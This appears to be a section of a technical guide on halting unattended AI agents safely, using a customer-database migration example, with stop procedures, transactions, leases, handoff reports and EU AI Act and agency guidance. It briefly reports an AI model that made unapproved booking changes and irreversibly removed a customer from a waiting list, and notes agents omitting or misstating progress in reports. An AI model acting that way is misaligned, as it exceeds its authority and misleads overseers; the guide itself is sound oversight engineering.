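The monitor should also limit the number of restarts and store the count where a restart can't erase it. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software counts repair rounds from a log on disk for this reason. When they removed that safeguard in a test, the count returned to zero after each restart and the run never ended.

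## Stopping an unattended agent safely and resuming its work

If a prompt, a retry and a restart all fail to revive a stalled agent, the monitor has to end the run, and nobody may look at what it left behind until morning. Software work is in a safe state if it meets four conditions:

- No operation is half applied.
- No temporary access is still open, such as a password created for the run.
- No subagent (an agent that the first one started) or scheduled job is still running.
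- A record outside the agent's memory shows where things stand.

An agent can be stopped safely before its work is finished. Suppose the online shop's developer has an agent copy 10,000 customer records from the old database to a new one in 20 batches of 500, and the agent halts after 6,000 records, or 12 batches. The shop still runs on the old database, so the only harm is a delay in copying the other 4,000 records. An exposed password or a subagent left running could do more harm overnight.

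### Why killing the process is not enough

On Linux, the command `kill -9` ends a process without letting it carry out another instruction. It reliably stops that one process but guarantees none of the four conditions:

| Condition | What can remain after the kill |
|---|---|
| Nothing half applied | 230 of the 500 records in a batch |
| No temporary access | A database password that works until it expires or someone revokes it |
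| Nothing still running | A subagent on another server, or a job scheduled for 3 a.m. |
| A record of the work | Only what the harness had already written to disk |

Programs that the agent started on the same computer can also keep running after it stops, because a child process (a program started by another program) normally continues when its parent ends. The database server is also a separate program and may finish a command it has already received.

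The plain `kill` command signals a process to end and lets it clean up first, but the process cleans up only what its developer wrote code for. Shutting down the whole container or virtual machine ends every program inside it, but programs outside it keep running.

### The stopping procedure

The harness or a separate supervisor should carry out the stop, because the model may be the part that is failing.

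1. Refuse new actions. The harness sends the model no more requests and rejects any tool call that has not started. It also cancels open approval requests. Otherwise the developer could approve a command at nine in the morning for a run that ended at two.
2. Finish or undo the current action. If batch 13 needs another ten seconds, the harness lets it finish. If the batch is stuck, the harness reverses it.
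3. Stop child processes. Each subagent goes through the first two steps and then ends. The harness also deletes scheduled jobs, which it can do reliably only if it listed each one when the agent created it.
4. Withdraw credentials. The harness revokes the run's passwords and access tokens and closes any network access it opened.
5. Save a checkpoint, using an account that belongs to the harness and not to the agent.
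6. Report to a person.

If the harness withdrew the credentials first, it might be unable to undo a half-finished batch. If it saved the checkpoint before stopping the subagents, one of them could write another batch and make the checkpoint wrong.

The order should change if the agent is destroying data or an attacker has taken control of it. The harness should then withdraw the credentials immediately, even if that leaves a batch half-applied, because a half-applied batch is easier to repair than a deleted database.

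Each step also needs a time limit. If a batch normally takes 30 seconds, the harness might allow 60 seconds for the second step and 30 for each of the others, so the whole stop takes at most three and a half minutes. When a step runs out of time, the harness kills whatever is still running, moves on, and reports that the step failed.

### How far the comparison with machines goes

Killing the process is like cutting a machine's power immediately, while the procedure above is like bringing the machine to a controlled stop and then cutting its power. The time limits serve the same purpose as a timer that cuts the power if the machine's brakes fail. An agent that pauses but keeps its credentials is like a robot arm that stands still with its motors powered, because a fault could restart either one.

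Cutting the power soon stops a motor, but killing an agent's process may not stop commands it has already sent to other computers. An email service that has accepted 500 messages will deliver them after the process is dead. Revoking the agent's credentials is therefore closer to cutting the power than killing its process is. Even that may not stop a job if the server checked them only when the job began.

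Unlike a press, which can't restore a sheet of metal it has cut, a database can return exactly to its state before batch 13. Between batches, an agent has no change in progress, so killing it immediately leaves the data intact. A developer can make kills much less dangerous by reducing the number of moments when one could do damage.

### Stopping between batches or during one

The old database still holds all 10,000 customers in each of these cases, but a careless restart would cause different problems:

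| Where the run stops | Records in the new database | Result of a careless restart |
|---|---|---|
| Between batches 12 and 13 | 6,000 | Starting from the first record creates 6,000 duplicates |
| During batch 13, after 230 records | 6,230 | Repeating the batch creates 230 duplicates, and skipping it leaves out 270 customers |
| After "I'll now delete the originals" | 6,000 | The agent may delete 4,000 records that have no copy |

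A transaction removes most of the risk of stopping during a batch. It is a group of changes that a database applies either completely or not at all:

```
begin transaction
    insert records 6,001 to 6,500 into the new database
    set last_completed_batch = 13 in the new database
commit
```

If the process dies before the commit, the database discards the unfinished batch and keeps the 6,000 earlier records. The checkpoint is part of the same transaction, so it always matches the records.

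If the harness keeps the checkpoint in a separate file, a crash can leave a checkpoint that doesn't match the committed work. If the harness updates the file first and crashes before committing a batch of 500 customers, the resumed run will skip them. If it commits first and crashes before updating the file, the resumed run will process them again. Repetition is easier to make harmless, so the harness should commit first.

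Even with a transaction, the connection may fail after the database commits batch 13 but before the confirmation reaches the harness. The new database then holds 6,500 records, but the harness has received only an error, so it has to query the database to find out whether the batch was committed.

### Making repeated work harmless

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Setting a customer's city to Boston is idempotent, but adding 10 loyalty points is not. The developer can make the copying idempotent by requiring customer numbers in the new database to be unique and having each write insert a record or replace the one with the same number. If a run without transactions stops after 230 records of batch 13, repeating the batch replaces those 230 and adds the other 270, bringing the total to 6,500 with no duplicates.

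Replacing records can cause a different error if some customers already use the new database. Repeating a batch could overwrite an address that a customer has changed there. The agent should therefore replace a record only when the old database has the newer version.

For actions outside the database, such as charging a card, many services accept an idempotency key, a label attached to the request. The service won't carry out a second request with the same label. The harness should build the key from the task, for example `march-renewal-customer-6231`, rather than let the model choose it, because a resumed model might choose a new label for the same charge and the service would charge the customer again. Some services discard keys after about a day, so a run that stops on Friday and resumes on Monday may need to check past charges first.

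### Stopping after announcing a deletion

Suppose the agent has copied 6,000 records when it writes, "The customers are in the new database. I'll now delete the originals." It then ends its turn without a tool call. The originals are intact because the agent never issued a delete command. If the log contains a delete command but no result, someone has to count the originals to find out how many were deleted.

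Replying "continue" was a good response in the discount run, where the agent hadn't done what it promised, but here it could lead the agent to delete 4,000 customer records that haven't been copied. A harness that sends "continue" automatically could cause the same loss while everyone is asleep. Anthropic's instructions, described earlier, tell the model to keep its promises but stop before destructive actions, and the model might apply the wrong rule. The agent's account should therefore be able to read the old database but not delete from it. The developer can delete the originals once all 10,000 copies have passed a check.

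Some steps take effect immediately and can't be part of a transaction. For these, the developer can define a compensating action, which is a second step that counteracts the first. For a run that prepares and announces the new database, the list might be:

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Create a temporary account | Delete the account |
| Open a network connection to the new database | Close it |
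| Copy a batch | Remove that batch from the new database |
| Email customers about the move | None, only a correction |

The harness normally runs the compensating actions in reverse order, from the last step to the first. It should record each compensating action before taking the corresponding step. If it opened a connection first and then crashed, there would be no record that the connection needed closing. The compensating actions should also be idempotent, because a crash can interrupt them too.

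The last row matters most because a step with no compensating action needs approval beforehand. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses a case that ABC News reported on August 10. An AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and could not reverse the removal.

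### Keeping a second agent out

A lease is a right that expires unless its holder renews it. Using one reduces the risk that a replacement will copy records at the same time as an agent wrongly presumed to have stopped. For example, an agent might hold a five-minute lease on the copying job and renew it every minute. If the agent stops running, the lease expires four to five minutes later and the replacement can take over.

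Credentials can expire in the same way. If each database password lasts 15 minutes, the agent loses access within that time even if the stopping procedure never runs. Security advice in New Business recommends using temporary credentials where possible and revoking elevated access when the task is complete.

An agent can lose its lease without noticing. If its computer sleeps for ten minutes during a batch, the replacement may start before the first computer wakes up and continues writing. To block these late writes, the system gives every new lease a higher number, and the agent sends that number with each write. Once the database has received a write under lease 8, it rejects any write under lease 7.

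### Durable execution

Durable execution systems such as Temporal save a program's progress automatically. In Temporal, the developer writes the overall sequence as a workflow and each step that interacts with outside systems as an activity. Temporal stores the result of every completed activity in a history.

If the machine running the workflow crashes after batch 12, another machine runs the workflow code again from the beginning. Temporal supplies the stored results for batches 1 to 12 instead of repeating the work, so batch 13 is the first to run.

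This requires the workflow to make the same decisions every time it receives the same results. A language model may answer the same prompt differently, so each call to the model has to be an activity. The second machine then gets the recorded answer and follows the same path. A crash can also come after an activity finishes but before Temporal stores its result. Temporal will normally run that activity again, so copying a batch still has to be idempotent.

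Temporal offers two ways to end a workflow deliberately. Cancellation lets the workflow run its cleanup steps, such as closing the connection to the new database. Termination ends the workflow immediately without cleanup, so an operator who chooses it for speed may leave the same problems as `kill -9`.

### What the handoff report should contain

Chen and colleagues describe a useful handoff as one that gives the obstacle, the agent's progress, the help it needs, and an observable condition for resuming. After an unattended stop, the report should also list anything uncertain or left open. If the new database ran out of space during batch 13, the report might be:

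```
Stopped:       2:14 a.m., by the monitor, after 30 minutes without progress
Task:          copy 10,000 customers; keep the originals
Obstacle:      the new database has no free space
Confirmed:     batches 1-12 (6,000 customers), compared at 2:16 a.m.
Uncertain:     batch 13, sent but not confirmed
Still running: nothing, checked at 2:16 a.m.
Access:        database password revoked at 2:15 a.m.
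Help needed:   add storage to the new database
Resume when:   the new database has at least 5 GB free
Not approved:  deleting the originals
```

The harness can measure most of these facts itself. It should especially do so for the progress lines, because agents omit progress from their tickets more often than anything else. A script can check whether 5 GB are free, but a condition like "when the storage problem is fixed" would leave the next agent to guess.

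The model has to supply some of the rest, such as why it rejected an approach. Anthropic's instructions for summarizing a long conversation ask the model to preserve six kinds of information:

- problems that came up and how it handled them
- approaches that it tried or set aside, and why
- decisions, preferences and limits, stated exactly
- what is complete
- what is still open or promised
- details that would be hard to reconstruct, such as names and numbers

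The model should keep the user's statements close to the original wording, and can condense its own reasoning much further.

The promises need careful wording, because a new agent could take "delete the originals" in the summary's list of next steps as an instruction. The report above avoids this by labeling the deletion as not approved.

### Checking the actual state before resuming

Even an accurate report can be out of date by nine in the morning. Customers may have changed their addresses, opened accounts or closed them, and a colleague may have copied some of the remaining records by hand. The report may also have been wrong from the start, if the agent claimed to have copied a batch that it never wrote. A resumed agent should therefore use the notes to decide what to check, and the two databases to decide what to do:

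1. The harness confirms that the old run has ended and takes a new lease.
2. It tests the condition for resuming and issues new credentials.
3. A script compares the databases customer by customer.
4. The agent copies whatever is missing or out of date.
5. The completion check runs on all the records, including those from the first run.

The comparison in the third step is:

```
to copy = customers in the old database who have no record
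          in the new one, or only an older version there
```

Suppose the first run copied records without a transaction and stopped after 230 records of batch 13, leaving the new database short of 3,770 customers. If 12 of the customers already copied changed their details overnight and 5 new ones registered, the list contains 3,787 records. The agent doesn't need to know where the first run stopped, and it creates no duplicates. A second comparison in the other direction finds customers who closed their accounts overnight and whose copies the shop may have to delete.

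Counting records is a weaker check than comparing them, because if the new database allows duplicates, a total of 6,000 could mean 5,500 customers with one batch of 500 copied twice. Comparing 10,000 records takes little time. With billions, the script could calculate a short code from the contents of each batch in both databases and compare individual records only where the codes differ.

The developer can test all of this on a copy of the data by killing the run at different points, resuming it and comparing the databases. Random kills will probably miss the gap between the commit and the confirmation, which is the most delicate moment. If that gap lasts 10 milliseconds in a 30-second batch, a random kill hits it about once in 3,000 attempts, so the developer should also program the harness to crash during the gap.

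### The stop requirement in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a safe way to stop. The rule is in paragraph 4(e) of *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online copy of the current text. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

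Providers have to meet this requirement "as appropriate and proportionate". They can build the measure into the system or specify one for the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to put in place. Article 14 doesn't define a safe state, but a button that only kills the process could easily fail to leave an agent that changes records in one. Overseers must also be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies, so a high-risk agent that works overnight would probably need an alarm that reaches someone who can stop it.

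According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system can be high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is a product under the safety laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment, as some medical devices do. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI in machinery follows the Machinery Regulation instead, as described earlier.

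The second covers the uses listed in Annex III. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* gives the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Article 6 exempts some systems in these areas, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task and don't profile people. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk. The agent that copies the shop's customer records probably isn't, so Article 14 would not require it to have a stop procedure.

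General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. A company that gives a high-risk purpose to an agent not classified as high-risk can take on the provider's obligations. The draft also treats agents that work together toward a high-risk purpose as one system, as Mondaq explains, and having a person approve the results doesn't change the classification. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission could still change them before adopting a final version.

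The amendments, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review. They postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, and their safety components | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

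The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both new dates. Mondaq gives August 2026 as the original date for both groups, but the European Commission's draft and the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) give August 2027 for Annex I. Under the Act, systems already on the market generally don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

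### Official guidance on interrupting agents

On May 1, 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance that covers a wider range of agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the Australian edition. A passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, advises organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment" before efficiency. For the copying agent, this would mean keeping the originals for a few more weeks, even if that takes extra storage.

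In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed ways to interrupt or halt an agent among its suggested controls, along with live monitoring, alerts and logs of the agent's actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's IMDA, concentrates on what happens before a stop. It counts the reversibility of an agent's actions as a factor in the agent's risk, and recommends human approval for irreversible ones. It also acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee every agent when an organization runs many. Requiring approval at a few important steps is therefore more realistic than having someone watch for the moment to stop an agent.

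Australia's Digital Transformation Agency comes closest to the procedure described here, recommending kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning to halt an agent quickly, contain the harm and restore the last known safe state. It also warns that agents decommissioned badly or late can keep their access and continue to act. The last safe state depends on how the agent saved its work. If each batch was a transaction, the shop can return to the end of batch 12 and lose nothing. If the only restore point is a backup of both databases from the previous evening, restoring it would discard all 6,000 copies and every change customers made overnight.
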